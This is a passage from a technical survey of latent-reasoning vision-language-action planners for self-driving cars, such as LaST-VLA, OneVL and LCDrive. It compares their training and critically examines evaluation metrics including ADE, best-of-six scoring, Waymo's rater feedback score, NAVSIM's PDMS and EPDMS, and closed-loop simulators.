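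Phase two restores access to the image because 48 vectors cannot carry every detail. Reinforcement learning follows, using GRPO with eight sampled answers per scene and the adapters frozen. The reward is mostly PDMS, with small additions for correct formatting and for ending near the human's endpoint. Unlike LCDrive's reward, it does not penalize every departure from the human's path, but the final scores then use the same metric the planner was trained on. The three stages took about 1, 3.5 and 48 hours on eight GPUs.

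Luo and colleagues tested whether the targets matter by training the same planner with latent steps but without teachers. After reinforcement learning it reached a PDMS of 89.8, compared with 91.3 with both teachers. A version with no reasoning steps scored 86.0. Adding latent steps therefore accounts for 3.8 points, and supervising them for another 1.5. The score of the version without teachers was still fluctuating late in training, so the 89.8 depends somewhat on when the researchers stopped.

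The choice of teacher made surprisingly little difference. After reinforcement learning, Cosmos alone scored 90.9, VGGT alone 91.0, and the two together 91.3. Before reinforcement learning, the scores were further apart, at 85.8, 86.4 and 87.3. VGGT describes the geometry of the scene and does not forecast, but its features helped as much as those of Cosmos, which was built to predict video. The latent steps may therefore help partly by giving the planner better information about where things are, which it needs before it can forecast anything.

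Changing the number of latent steps moved the score by at most 0.5 points, and taking VGGT's features from a different layer moved it by at most 0.7. Differences that small could come from chance variation between training runs. The planner's worst failures happened when a sharp turn took the path outside the front camera's view, and the planner sometimes left the road. No training target for the latent steps can fix this, because the information needed is missing from the camera image.

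### Decoding into words and future frames

*OneVL* (Lu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses targets that a person could look at. During training, one extra network has to turn the latent steps into a written explanation, and another has to turn them into pictures of the road a moment ahead.

Xiaomi's *OneVL* starts from Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. Its sequence contains four visual and two language latent steps, written as ordinary vocabulary tokens (35 visual and 20 language, according to the project page). The tokens are the same for every scene, but the hidden state the model computes at each one depends on the image, the navigation command and the car's motion. Because the tokens are known in advance, the model can process all 55 in a single pass before it writes the path. No predicted state is fed back as the next input, so there is no rollout when the car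 drives, and the world model exists only during training.

The language decoder receives the hidden states of the language tokens and learns to reproduce a written rationale for the scene. The visual decoder receives the hidden states of the visual tokens, along with the encoded current image, and predicts the camera frames half a second and one second later. It writes these frames as codes from a vocabulary of 131,072 image codes. The combined loss is:

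loss = path loss + 1.0 × text loss + 0.1 × frame loss

The frame loss has the smaller weight because reconstructing images is the harder task and would otherwise dominate training. Each decoder is a 4-billion-parameter model, so training needs about three times the memory of the planner alone. After training, the planner drives without either decoder.

The order of training matters a great deal here. The visual decoder first learns to predict future frames from the current image alone, without any connection to the planner, because latent steps that carry no information would only hinder it. Three stages follow:

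- Stage 0 trains the planner to produce paths with the latent tokens in place, so that their hidden states begin to carry something useful.
- Stage 1 freezes the planner and trains both decoders to interpret those hidden states.
- Stage 2 trains everything together, and the decoders' errors now change the planner's latent steps as well.

The full system scored 88.84 PDMS on NAVSIM. It scored 88.53 without the language decoder and 87.97 without the visual decoder. The same base model with no reasoning scored 87.47. Lu and colleagues argue that the visual decoder helps more because planning a path is a spatial task, and a future frame records where things will be, while a sentence only names them. The scores are consistent with this explanation, but the differences between successive scores are all under one point.

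Training everything together from the start, instead of in stages, lowered the score to 67.13, about twenty points below the score with no latent steps. The unstaged version apparently also had less training in total, but that would hardly explain such a large drop, and the training curves give a more direct explanation.

The visual decoder has a weakness that LaST-VLA's adapters partly avoid. The decoder receives the current image, and most of a road looks much the same half a second later, so it can predict much of the later frame without using the latent steps. The latent steps only have to supply what the current image doesn't determine, such as how far the silver car will have moved across or how much the planner's own car will have slowed. Planning needs this information, but it occupies few pixels and so contributes little to the loss.

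### Motion, semantics and the present scene

*Drive-HWM* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the pixel problem by predicting optical flow, a map of how far each point in the image moves between frames. Flow discards colour, texture and lighting but keeps displacement, so the silver car's sideways drift stands out. A slow model predicts flow for several future steps at once, all from the same history, so an early error doesn't feed into later predictions. A fast model then predicts the next frame and the next action from the newest image and the slow model's vectors. These vectors come from just before the flow decoder; the flow itself is not passed on, because the same displacement means different things for a pedestrian, a vehicle or a moving camera. The slow model's forecast uses past actions but no future ones, so it does not indicate how braking would change the scene.

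*DriveWorld-VLA* makes its forecasts depend on candidate actions. Like FutureX, it predicts scene features rather than pixels. Its planner decides directly from the world model's latent states, whereas FutureX passes them to a separate summarizer. It reports 91.3 PDMS, level with LaST-VLA. *DeepSight* predicts what occupies each part of the road, as seen from above, for consecutive future frames in parallel. It adds written reasoning in difficult situations.

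*DynVLA* addresses the redundancy of future images more directly. According to *OneVL*, it models the similarity between frames to use less computation on parts that hardly change. *ColaVLA* (2025) keeps perception, reasoning and control in one shared latent space, because information gets lost when a vision-language model guides a separate planner that represents the scene differently.

A latent step need not describe the future. *Think Densely, Act Sparsely* (2026) presents LECDrive, whose latent tokens learn from three frozen vision models: DINOv3 for general visual features, SAM3 for outlining things such as vehicles and lane markings, and DepthAnything3 for distance. All three describe the current image. Trained on recordings alone, LECDrive reached 89.81 PDMS, compared with 86.04 for its base model. LECDrive also changed how the planner produces waypoints, so the latent tokens may not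 account for the whole gain. Still, this result and LaST-VLA's result for VGGT make it hard to assume that latent steps help a planner because they predict the future. To show that, a developer would have to compare present and future targets from the same teacher in the same planner.

### How failed training shows itself

Latent steps can collapse, losing the differences between scenes that the planner needs. In the extreme case, the vectors are nearly the same whether the silver car is cutting in or the road is empty. If the loss depends only on the final answer, no term in it keeps the vectors distinct. *SIM-CoT*, a language-model method cited by *OneVL*, found that latent steps collapse as their number grows if each one isn't supervised. It therefore adds a text decoder during training that ties each vector to one written step.

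Lu and colleagues adapted Coconut, *CODI* and *SIM-CoT* to driving, using the same base model as for OneVL. On NAVSIM the three methods scored 84.84, 83.92 and 84.21, all below the 87.47 of the version with no reasoning. *OneVL* attributes this to all three compressing language, which is already too abstract to preserve the geometry a path depends on. The paper's own ablation weakens that explanation, because OneVL without the visual decoder has only language to learn from and still scored 87.97 with staged training. The order of training seems to matter at least as much as the choice between words and pictures. The results also varied with the data. On recordings from *Alpamayo-R1*, *CODI* did slightly better than no reasoning, with an ADE of 3.22 m against 3.27 m.

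LaST-VLA's experiment fits less well with the idea that unsupervised latent steps collapse, because its version without teachers beat the version with no reasoning by 3.8 points. Reinforcement learning on the driving score may have given the vectors useful information that training on recordings alone would not have, or Coconut may have done poorly because it was adapted to a task it wasn't designed for. A low driving score isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Measuring how much the vectors differ from scene to scene would test more directly for the extreme form of collapse.

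Fixed targets stop a planner from lowering its latent loss by making the targets easier to predict. FutureX's encoder produces both the prediction's starting point and its target, so it could bring the latent loss to zero by encoding every scene identically. Only the path loss prevents this, because predicting the path well requires informative features. Cosmos and VGGT are frozen, and OneVL computes its image codes before training starts, so training cannot change these targets.

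Instability is easier to notice. When Lu and colleagues trained all of OneVL at once, the gradient norm, which measures the strength of the push on the model's weights, started at 378.22, compared with 0.28 in staged training. Such large updates damage what the base model learned in pretraining, and the path loss ended at 0.186 instead of 0.136. The frame loss spiked early, and the decoded frames bore no relation to the road in the input image because the decoder had memorised scenes from its training data. Memorisation can coexist with a low training loss, so a builder has to check the decoded frames on scenes outside that data. OneVL avoids these problems by training each part until it works well enough that its errors won't disrupt the others. LaST-VLA uses the teachers' targets to stabilise its latent steps, which stopped its score from swinging during reinforcement learning.

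The most awkward failure is a planner that works from the image without using its latent steps, because the losses still fall, the car still drives well, and the latent steps may even decode into sensible pictures. FutureX's summarizer, for example, receives *z*₀ along with the predicted descriptions, so it could base its corrections on the present scene alone. OneVL's decoders push the latent steps to hold useful information, but its path tokens can attend to the image throughout training, so they don't have to use that information.

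Of the three, only LaST-VLA stops the action tokens from attending directly to the image, which it does in phase one. When Luo and colleagues used ordinary attention in that phase instead, PDMS fell from 91.3 to 90.4. (The paper's text gives the difference as 2.0 points, but its table shows 0.9.) The higher score with the block is consistent with the planner relying more on its latent steps, but better-trained features could also explain it. In phase two the action tokens can attend to the image again, and the loss does not stop them from relying on it alone.

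## Checking a plan against recorded human driving

The simplest way to test a planner, with or without latent steps, is to give it the camera images from a recorded drive and measure how far its path is from the human driver's. This is an open-loop test, because the recording stays the same whatever path the planner proposes. It needs no simulator and runs quickly on thousands of clips. But its results depend on choices that are easy to overlook, such as how many paths the planner may try before the researchers score one.

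### Distances between two paths

Let *p̂*ᵢ be the planned position at step *i*, *p*ᵢ the logged position at the same moment, and *n* the number of steps. Vertical bars stand for straight-line distance in metres. ADE averages the distance over all steps, while final displacement error (FDE) uses only the last one:

ADE = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*p̂*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ|

FDE = |*p̂*ₙ − *p*ₙ|

Suppose the human in the cut-in brakes at once and settles about ten metres behind the silver car. The table gives each position as metres ahead, then metres to the left. Plan A brakes a little less than the human, and plan B brakes as hard as the human but drifts to the right.

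| Time | Human | Plan A | Plan B | Error of either plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | (13, 0) | (13, 0) | (13, 0) | 0 m |
| 2 s | (24, 0) | (24.4, 0) | (24, −0.4) | 0.4 m |
| 3 s | (35, 0) | (35.8, 0) | (35, −0.8) | 0.8 m |
| 4 s | (46, 0) | (47.2, 0) | (46, −1.2) | 1.2 m |

Both plans have an ADE of (0 + 0.4 + 0.8 + 1.2) / 4 = 0.6 m and an FDE of 1.2 m, but Plan B's error is more serious. Plan A still leaves almost nine metres to the silver car. In Plan B, the car's right-hand wheels are 0.4 m beyond the edge of the lane after four seconds, because a car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has only 0.8 m to spare on each side. If there is a kerb at the edge of the lane, the car has hit it by then.

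Neither measure takes the car's heading into account. Corner distance does, by placing a box the size of the car at each position and comparing the four corners:

corner distance = (1/4*n*) Σᵢ Σⱼ |*ĉ*ᵢⱼ − *c*ᵢⱼ|

Here *ĉ*ᵢⱼ and *c*ᵢⱼ are corner *j* of the planned and logged boxes at step *i*. If the planned centre of a 4.8 m long car is correct but its heading is off by 10°, the position error is zero but the corner distance is 0.45 m.

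Errors grow along the path, so the average displacement error (ADE) also depends on how many seconds of the path are measured. Tan and colleagues report that, before reinforcement learning, their oracle planner with rollouts had an ADE of 1.268 m over 6.4 seconds and 0.784 m over the first five seconds.

### The average path or the best of six

Many planners sample their output, so they can produce a different path each time they run on the same clip. Tan and colleagues sample six paths per clip and average the six errors. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) instead keeps only the smallest error for each clip and averages those:

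minADE₆ = average over clips of min(ADE₁, …, ADE₆)

*Counterfactual VLA* (2025) reports both average and best-of-six errors for the same models. Its planner without reasoning has an ADE of 1.83 m on average and 0.93 m for the best of six, and an FDE of 5.12 m and 2.59 m respectively. Scoring only the best of six therefore roughly halves the reported error with no change in the driving.

The choice between best-of-six and average ADE can also change which planner scores better. The paper's main model drafts a series of manoeuvres and then, in some scenes, writes a critique of the draft and revises it. With this reasoning available, its best-of-six ADE was 0.765 m and its average was 1.561 m. When the researchers prevented the same model from reasoning, the best-of-six figure worsened to 0.790 m but the average improved to 1.489 m.

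The best-of-six rule picks the sampled path closest to the human's, but a car on the road has no human path to compare against. *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* (2026) therefore treats minADE as an oracle measure and uses the error of the first sampled path as its main result. If the six paths are independent samples, their average error estimates the same quantity with less noise. *DriveFoundry* (2026) reports minADE to check whether at least one candidate is close to what the human did.

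Knowing that a planner's candidates include a good one is useful if the planner has some way of finding it. *SWIFT* (2026), a planner built on a video world model, scored 90.7 PDMS with a single path and 94.2 when a small learned scorer chose among 53 candidates. A perfect choice from the same 53 would have scored 98.5, so the scorer captured a little under half of the possible gain.

These rules make it unsafe to compare figures across papers. LCDrive's ADE of 1.626 m is an average of six, while the 0.911 m NVIDIA gives for Alpamayo 2 Super is a best of six. The difference in rules alone could account for a gap of that size. The two teams also used different clips.

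Even figures in the same table may be calculated by different rules. Tan and colleagues list a corner distance of 0.880 m for LCDrive beside the ADE of 1.626 m. If both figures came from the same samples and steps, the corner distance could hardly be smaller than the ADE. The displacement of a box's centre is the average of its four corner displacements, and the length of an average of vectors cannot exceed the average of their lengths. The corner distance probably comes from the best of the six samples or from a shorter stretch of the path.

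### Several good paths, one recording

A recording contains one driver's choice. Suppose half of all drivers would brake behind the silver car and the other half would move into a free lane 3.5 m to the right. Ignoring differences in speed, a planner that commits to either lane has an error of 0 m half the time and 3.5 m the other half, or 1.75 m on average. A planner that drives midway between the lanes has an error of 1.75 m every time. Both planners get the same ADE, and a training loss based on squared distance would favour the one that drives between the lanes. KE:SAI describes this effect at forks in the road, where a planner trained to minimise its average error steers between the lanes. Its own planner uses a diffusion loss, which lets it learn several separate paths and commit to one.

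The human driver's path may not be the best one available. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) used rules to score a very large set of alternative paths, and in 61.3% of scenes at least one scored higher than the human's. However, nearly all the human paths that scored below 95 out of 100 lost weighted points only for making too little progress. Many of the higher-scoring alternatives may therefore just have been faster, and a driver can have good reasons to go slowly.

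### Continuing at the same speed

The best-known failure of open-loop testing involved nuScenes, a set of recorded drives used to compare many early end-to-end planners. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a simple network on the car's own past path and speed, with no camera or laser data. It performed about as well as planners that used full perception, and its average displacement error was about 20% lower.

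In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) traced the result largely to the data. In 73.9% of nuScenes the car drives straight ahead, so a planner can do well by continuing its current motion. They removed the past path from the inputs because a human had driven it and it might reveal the answer. Their network received only speed, acceleration, heading and a driving command. Its average error was 0.35 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD and 0.46 m for UniAD, two prominent camera-based planners that also received the car's motion. A rule that held the current speed and direction had an error of 0.83 m, lower than the 1.03 m for a version of UniAD without motion inputs.

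The researchers then replaced VAD's camera images with blank ones. Its perception failed completely, but its planned paths hardly got worse. Changing the speed input made the paths much worse. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) later reported that setting the speed to zero raised VAD's displacement error by more than 800%.

Li and colleagues also counted how often the planned paths crossed the edge of the road. The network without cameras planned such paths in 2.93% of cases and UniAD in 1.59%, although UniAD had the larger displacement error. As with plans A and B, measuring distance alone would have missed this difference.

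In the cut-in, this shortcut would make the planner hold 50 km/h and brake too late. Developers design their training to prevent this. KE:SAI withholds the car's speed until the network has learned to interpret the images, and *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) removed the past path from its first stage of training for the same reason.

*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) defends open-loop tests, which some researchers concluded were worthless. It attributes the tests' problems to the mix of scenes and the choice of measures, and notes that the tests are fast enough to guide development. On this view, the remedy is a test set with fewer straight roads.

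### A more balanced set of clips

Tan and colleagues worked with PhysicalAI-AV's authors to build a set of 39,072 training clips and 23,758 validation clips from its 1,727 hours of driving. General driving makes up 30% of the set, and 14 specific scenarios, such as cut-ins, merging and turning, make up 5% each. Each of these scenarios therefore has nearly 1,200 validation clips, whereas the whole nuScenes validation set has 150.

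Cut-ins and merges are far more common in the test than on the road. This keeps easy scenes from dominating the average and allows a separate score for each scenario, but the overall score no longer estimates performance in everyday traffic. The mix of scenarios also directly affects that score. For example, the planner without reasoning had an average displacement error (ADE) of 1.27 m in general driving and 2.58 m in cut-ins.

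Balancing the scenarios probably weakens the shortcut of predicting the plan from the car's own motion without removing it. Two of the 14 scenarios are lane keeping and following the vehicle ahead, where continuing at the same speed is often right. Testing a planner that receives only the car's motion would show how much of the score is still possible with the shortcut alone, but Tan and colleagues do not report such a test.

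Other papers use different clips from the same dataset. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* selects 500 to match the make-up of the full test set of 61,599, nearly the opposite of balancing by scenario. NVIDIA calls its 1,434 samples challenging, while *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* calls a split of the same size nominal and adds a separate one of 273 unusual scenes. "Tested on PhysicalAI-AV" is therefore too vague for a comparison. *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* also estimates how much its results depend on the particular clips by resampling whole clips at random 10,000 times, using the same draw for every planner. This helps when planners differ by only a few centimetres.

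### Asking people to rate the paths

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, built a test that accepts more than one good answer. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, describe its 4,021 segments, which each last 20 seconds and show a rare situation. To measure how rare these situations are, they applied their search method to 6.4 million miles of driving logs. Automatic rules kept about 0.1% of the miles, and human reviewers cut that to 0.03%.

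For each segment, raters pick the moment when the critical event becomes visible. A prediction model generates up to 64 paths for the next five seconds, and software narrows them to a varied set, usually of fewer than twelve. The raters choose three, including at least one appropriate path, and score each from 0 to 10. They start at 10 and deduct two points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. They can deduct more if several problems occur together.

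The rater feedback score (RFS) then compares the planner's path with these three. Around each rated path is a trust region, which allows an error of 4 m along the road and 1 m to the side after three seconds, and 7.2 m and 1.8 m after five. These limits apply at 11 m/s (40 km/h) and above, and they shrink to half at walking pace. Let *s* be the raters' score, and let *m* be the planner's error divided by the limit, using whichever direction gives the larger result. Then:

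score = *s* if *m* ≤ 1

score = *s* × 0.1^(*m* − 1) if *m* > 1

The planner receives the highest score that any of the three paths gives it, averaged over the two times, with a minimum of 4. Waymo's challenge page, *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, instead uses the score from the closest rated path, which could differ where trust regions overlap. The benchmark result is the mean over eleven scenario types.

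LCDrive's reward would probably penalize the planner described earlier, which starts braking a second before the human and ends up 2.8 m further back. If the raters gave the human's path a 10, RFS would also give this planner a 10, because 2.8 m is within both limits.

But the same tolerance covers plan B, which is 0.8 m to the right after three seconds and will be 1.6 m to the right after five if the drift continues. Both distances are within the limits, so a plan that hits the kerb could also earn a 10. The raters judge three example paths, not the planner's own. Because of the floor of 4, a planner that turns right when every rated path turns left scores no worse than one that follows a poorly rated path.

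Xu and colleagues tell raters to select a frame in which the recorded vehicle has already begun to respond. The planner receives that vehicle's past four seconds of motion, so the start of any braking may give it a clue to the right answer.

Even so, the ratings track simulated outcomes much better than distance does. The supplement to the conference version, *WOD-E2E* (2026), replayed rated paths in a simulator where other road users react. The path with the best RFS was also the best by the simulator's measures in 82% of cases, compared with 51% for ADE. This is good evidence for the raters' judgement but doesn't test the trust regions, because the simulated car followed the rated paths themselves.

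The two measures also rank planners differently. In the results that *DriveMA* (2026) collects, FROST-Drive has a five-second ADE of 3.57 m and an RFS of 7.86, while Swin-Trajectory has a better ADE, 2.81 m, and a worse RFS, 7.54. ADE on this leaderboard is measured from the top-rated path, so it isn't comparable with ADE from other datasets.

Scores have risen slowly since Poutine won the 2025 challenge with 7.99. DriveMA reached 8.079 in May 2026, and *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) reported 8.135 in October. Seo and Joa used NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 and a controller that adjusts how strongly the written reasoning influences the path. Waymo's *Challenges* page lists no formal contest for 2026, but the leaderboard remains open. LCDrive, FutureX, LaST-VLA and OneVL are missing from Seo and Joa's list of the ten best earlier methods, so we cannot yet use human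 ratings to tell how these latent planners compare with text planners.

Rowe and colleagues found that the recorded human paths score 8.13 on the validation set, so a planner that imitated them perfectly would still fall well short of 10. The latest scores don't show that planners match the recorded drivers, because scores seem to run higher on the validation set than on the hidden test. Before reinforcement learning, Rowe and colleagues' planner scored 8.12 on the validation set and 7.91 on the hidden test.

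### When the recording is also the reward

LCDrive is trained to reduce average displacement error (ADE), which is also its main test metric. The test clips are separate from the training clips, so a lower ADE still shows that the planner learned something that applies to new scenes. But it is weaker evidence of better driving, because training rewards anything that brings the plan closer to the recorded path, including copying a driver's late reaction.

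Measures outside the reward are more informative. In the oracle version with rollouts, reinforcement learning reduced ADE, but corner distance rose from 0.691 m to 0.739 m. If the corner figures come from the best of six samples, the rise may only mean that training made the samples more alike. In the deployable version, corner distance fell slightly and collisions fell by almost half, which is better evidence that the training helped than the ADE result alone.

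Human ratings have the same problem once developers train on them. Rowe and colleagues trained Poutine with RFS as the reward on fewer than 500 rated frames, and *DriveMA* used the same reward on 479. Xu and colleagues note that Poutine gained more from the RFS reward than AutoVLA, another planner, gained from an ADE reward, although the two planners also differ in training data and prompts. The hidden test guards against memorised scenes, but a planner can still learn to exploit the trust regions in RFS.

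A developer can avoid this problem by training on one measure and testing on another. Seo and Joa trained a version of their controller on displacement errors, which fell by 16.5% on new scenes. They then ran the planner in simulation, where 262 of 300 drives ended without an at-fault collision or leaving the road, up from 252.

### Checking the forecasts as well as the plan

A recording also shows where other road users went, so builders can use it to test a latent planner's intermediate forecasts. If the third pair of world-model tokens describes where another car will be in three seconds, a builder could compare that position with the recorded one and report the error in metres. This would reveal when a planner brakes at the right time but wrongly predicts that the other car will stay in its lane.

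Nobody can yet make that comparison for LCDrive, because the model has no decoder to turn its tokens back into positions. When Tan and colleagues illustrate a reasoning trace, they draw the true agent states instead of the model's predictions. A builder can still measure the difference between a predicted vector and its target, but the result has no physical unit, and a small difference may hide a large error about one car among 64. Testing whether each prediction is closer to its own clip's target than to those of other clips would reveal forecasts that ignore the scene, but not ones that put a car in the wrong lane. Written reasoning is easier to grade. *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* uses an automatic judge to compare each trace with a reference explanation, although a good match doesn't show that the trace is faithful.

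Even with a decoder, the recorded traffic would be a fair standard only for proposals close to what the human did. In the oracle version, LCDrive's proposals average about a metre from the human's path over five seconds, so many of them are probably close enough, but a proposal to brake hard would not be.

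## Rule-based scores and closed-loop simulation

Plans A and B have the same average displacement error, although plan A follows the silver car safely and plan B drifts onto the kerb. A rule-based score can distinguish them because it checks, for example, whether a car on each path would hit something or leave the road. Most of the latent planners described so far report PDMS, the rule-based score of the NAVSIM benchmark.

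### PDMS for one scene

*NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, computes the score for each scene as

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

Each of the five subscores lies between 0 and 1, and papers usually multiply the result by 100.

- NC, for collisions, is 0 if the car is at fault in hitting a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise.
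- DAC, for drivable area, is 0 if the car leaves the road.
- EP, for progress, compares the distance covered with what PDM-Closed could safely cover. PDM-Closed is a rule-based planner that receives the true positions of everything in the scene.
- TTC, for time to collision, is 0 if at any moment the car would soon hit something by keeping its speed and direction.
- C, for comfort, depends on how sharply the car accelerates and brakes.

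Suppose the planner brakes gently behind the silver car, stays clear of it and covers 80% of the reference distance. Its score is 1 × 1 × (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 1 + 2 × 1) / 12 = 0.917, or 91.7 on a 100-point scale.

If it holds 50 km/h instead, the twelve-metre gap shrinks to 0.9 m after four seconds, when NAVSIM stops scoring. There is no collision by then, so NC is 1. TTC is 0, so even with perfect progress and comfort the score is at most (5 + 0 + 2) / 12 = 0.583, or 58.3. The crash would come 0.3 seconds after scoring stops. If the silver car had started ten metres ahead, the crash would come after 3.6 seconds. NC would then be 0, and the score would be 0 × 1 × 7/12 = 0, however good the rest of the drive was. Plan B also scores 0, because it takes the car off the road.

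The benchmark averages these scene scores. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against putting averaged subscores into the formula instead. For LaST-VLA, doing so would give 89.5, while its actual PDMS is 91.3. The first figure is lower because a scene with a crash usually fails the TTC check too, and applying the formula to averages penalizes that scene twice.

### The human driver's score

The recorded human paths score 94.8. They lose almost all of their points on progress, where they average 87.5, because progress is measured against PDM-Closed, which is given the location of everything and can cover more ground.

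The choice of scenes also raises the human score. The human scores 91 on the unfiltered data, but NAVSIM excludes scenes where the human's path scored below 80, partly to remove labelling errors. This filter removes any scene in which the human appears to hit another road user, so it guarantees the human's perfect collision record.

A second filter removed scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and direction. That rule scores 79 on the unfiltered data and about 21 on the final test set. A network that receives only the car's own motion and a navigation command scores 65.6, compared with 84.0 for TransFuser. On nuScenes, such a network did as well as planners with cameras, so NAVSIM is a better test of whether a planner uses its sensor data.

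The best planners now come close to the human PDMS. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports 94.6 for DrivoR, a camera-based planner trained with additional simulated data. DrivoR's progress subscore of 91.6 is higher than the human drivers', which offsets its failures elsewhere. Its collision subscore of 99.1 implies at-fault collisions in at least about a hundred of the roughly 12,000 test scenes. A planner can therefore come close to the human PDMS with a much worse collision record than human drivers.

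Three training runs of TransFuser that differed only in their random seed had PDMS scores of 83.3, 84.0 and 84.4. A half-point gap between two latent planners could therefore easily come from chance.

### Why replay is not closed-loop

In NAVSIM, the planner receives one set of sensor readings and commits to a four-second path. A controller then steers a simple simulated car along that path, while all other road users repeat their recorded movements regardless of what the car does. The planner gets no new readings as the car moves. The benchmark is therefore not closed-loop, although FutureX describes it that way and LaST-VLA calls PDMS, the benchmark's score, a closed-loop metric.

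The simulation has a limited loop, in which the controller keeps correcting the simulated car's steering to follow the path. This may be why *FlowR2A* (2026) uses the phrase "closed-loop log-replay simulation". This loop only tests whether a car could follow the path. The main reason to run a closed-loop test is to see whether the planner would recover after the car drifted half a metre off course, and the controller's loop can't test that.

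PDMS is still a better guide to closed-loop driving than distance from the human's path. NAVSIM tested 37 rule-based and 114 learned planners in nuPlan, a simulator where a planner can replan ten times a second for 15 seconds. For every type of planner, PDMS correlated more closely with the closed-loop results than a distance-based score did. However, the planners received the true positions of other road users, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of mistakes in interpreting camera images.

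*NAVSIM* cautions that a high PDMS does not always mean good closed-loop driving. A strong closed-loop planner can also have a relatively low PDMS. PDM-Closed is the best planner in nuPlan among those that receive true positions, but it scores 89.1 PDMS, below LaST-VLA, which drives from a single camera image.

### When the reward is also the test

Reinforcement learning with a reward based mainly on PDMS raised LaST-VLA's PDMS from 87.3 to 91.3. The gain came from progress, which rose from 80.5 to 86.8, and staying on the road, which rose from 95.4 to 97.9. The collision and time-to-collision subscores remained at 98.7 and 95.6, so the planner did not get any better at avoiding other road users.

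These are real gains on scenes outside the training set, but the test misses the same errors as the reward. PDMS ignores traffic lights and stop signs, and it doesn't penalize a car when another vehicle hits it from behind. If training taught the planner to run red lights or brake sharply in front of a following car, PDMS might not detect either behavior.

Luo and colleagues argue that LaST-VLA has not merely overfitted to PDMS, because it also scored 87.1 on the extended version used in NAVSIM v2. This is weak evidence, since the extended score keeps PDMS's collision, road, progress and TTC subscores. It adds a traffic-light subscore, but LaST-VLA scores 99.7 on it and a planner that receives only the car's own motion scores 99.6, so it hardly separates planners that can see the lights from those that can't.

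FutureX learns from the human driver's path and never trains on PDMS, so its PDMS of 90.2 is a more independent result. The natural way to check a planner trained on PDMS is to run it in a closed-loop simulator that uses a different score.

### What NAVSIM v2 adds

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduced the extended score, EPDMS. For a single set of sensor readings, *SparseDriveV2* (2026) gives it as

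EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × LK + 2 × C + 2 × EC) / 16

*DriveVLA-M0* (2026) explains the new terms. DDC penalizes driving the wrong way, and TLC penalizes traffic-light violations. LK is 0 if the car stays too far from the centre of its lane for too long, except at intersections. EC compares the planner's consecutive paths and is 0 if their acceleration differs too much, as it might if the planner kept switching between braking and not braking.

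EPDMS also does not penalize a planner for breaking a rule that the human driver broke in the same scene. If the human moved well off the lane centre to pass a parked van, LK counts as 1 whatever the planner does. This keeps sensible driving and map errors from lowering the score. But if the human ran a red light, the planner can run it too without losing points, and *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* acknowledges that this filter may hide important failures.

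The filter has also made scores hard to compare, because the original code applied it incorrectly. *DriveFuture* (2026) reports that the same planner scores 86.4 with that code and 89.9 with the corrected code. LaST-VLA's results table lists 76.7 for TransFuser and 84.5 for another planner, DiffusionDrive, in the same column. According to *DriveFuture*, the 76.7 comes from the original code and the 84.5 from the corrected code, so the table's ranking is unreliable.

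The larger change in NAVSIM v2 is a second stage. Before the test, the developers reconstruct each scene in three dimensions and render about twelve views from places the car might have reached four seconds later. The views differ in position, direction and speed. The planner plans again from each view, and the views nearest the end of the path it planned in the first stage count most. The final score is the product of the two stages' results.

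This needs about 13 planner runs per scene, compared with 80 for eight seconds of closed-loop simulation. It also matches closed-loop results somewhat better than the best open-loop measure does, with an *R*² of 0.8 against 0.7. It is still not fully closed-loop, because the views exist before the planner makes its first decision.

An experiment with LTF, the camera-only planner that FutureX builds on, shows why the second stage matters. LTF scored 62.3 on real images and 61.0 on rendered images of the same views, so rendering lowered the score only slightly. It scored 44.2 from the displaced positions. A planner trained on human driving has seen few of the situations its own errors lead to, and ordinary replay does not test how it handles them.

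Papers often report EPDMS without this second stage, although *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* discourages this. LaST-VLA's score of 87.1 appears to be single-stage, because the scores it lists for other planners match single-stage results elsewhere.

DriveFuture, which plans from a latent prediction of the future scene, reports a two-stage score of 55.5, compared with 56.6 for PDM-Closed, which leads the March 2026 leaderboard. DriveFuture also uses a separate scorer to choose among its candidate paths, and without the scorer it reached only 34.6. Conditioning the plan on the predicted future accounted for 3.7 of those 34.6 points, so the scorer apparently contributed far more than the latent prediction.

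### Simulators that show the planner its own mistakes

In a closed-loop simulator, the planner receives a new image after each movement and must plan again. CARLA draws these images with computer graphics, so developers can create any situation, but the streets do not look quite real. Bench2Drive, a test built on CARLA, has 220 routes covering 44 kinds of interaction. *DriveDPO* (2025) explains that a route counts as a success only if the car arrives in time without breaking a traffic rule. A separate driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for violations. *BLUE* (2026) combines three CARLA tests with NAVSIM, which adds real recorded images but does not model how errors build up in closed-loop driving.

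HUGSIM and AlpaSim reconstruct scenes from recordings of real streets and render what the cameras would see from wherever the planner has driven the car. The images look more like the planner's training data, but the available scenes depend on what someone recorded. *Driving on Registers* tests DrivoR in HUGSIM as well as NAVSIM, and reports how much of the road DrivoR completes and an overall driving score at each difficulty level.

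NVIDIA, which develops AlpaSim, notes that other drivers in a closed-loop simulation react only if the simulator models their behaviour. Without such a model, the silver car will cut in exactly as recorded, even if the planner's car is now beside it.

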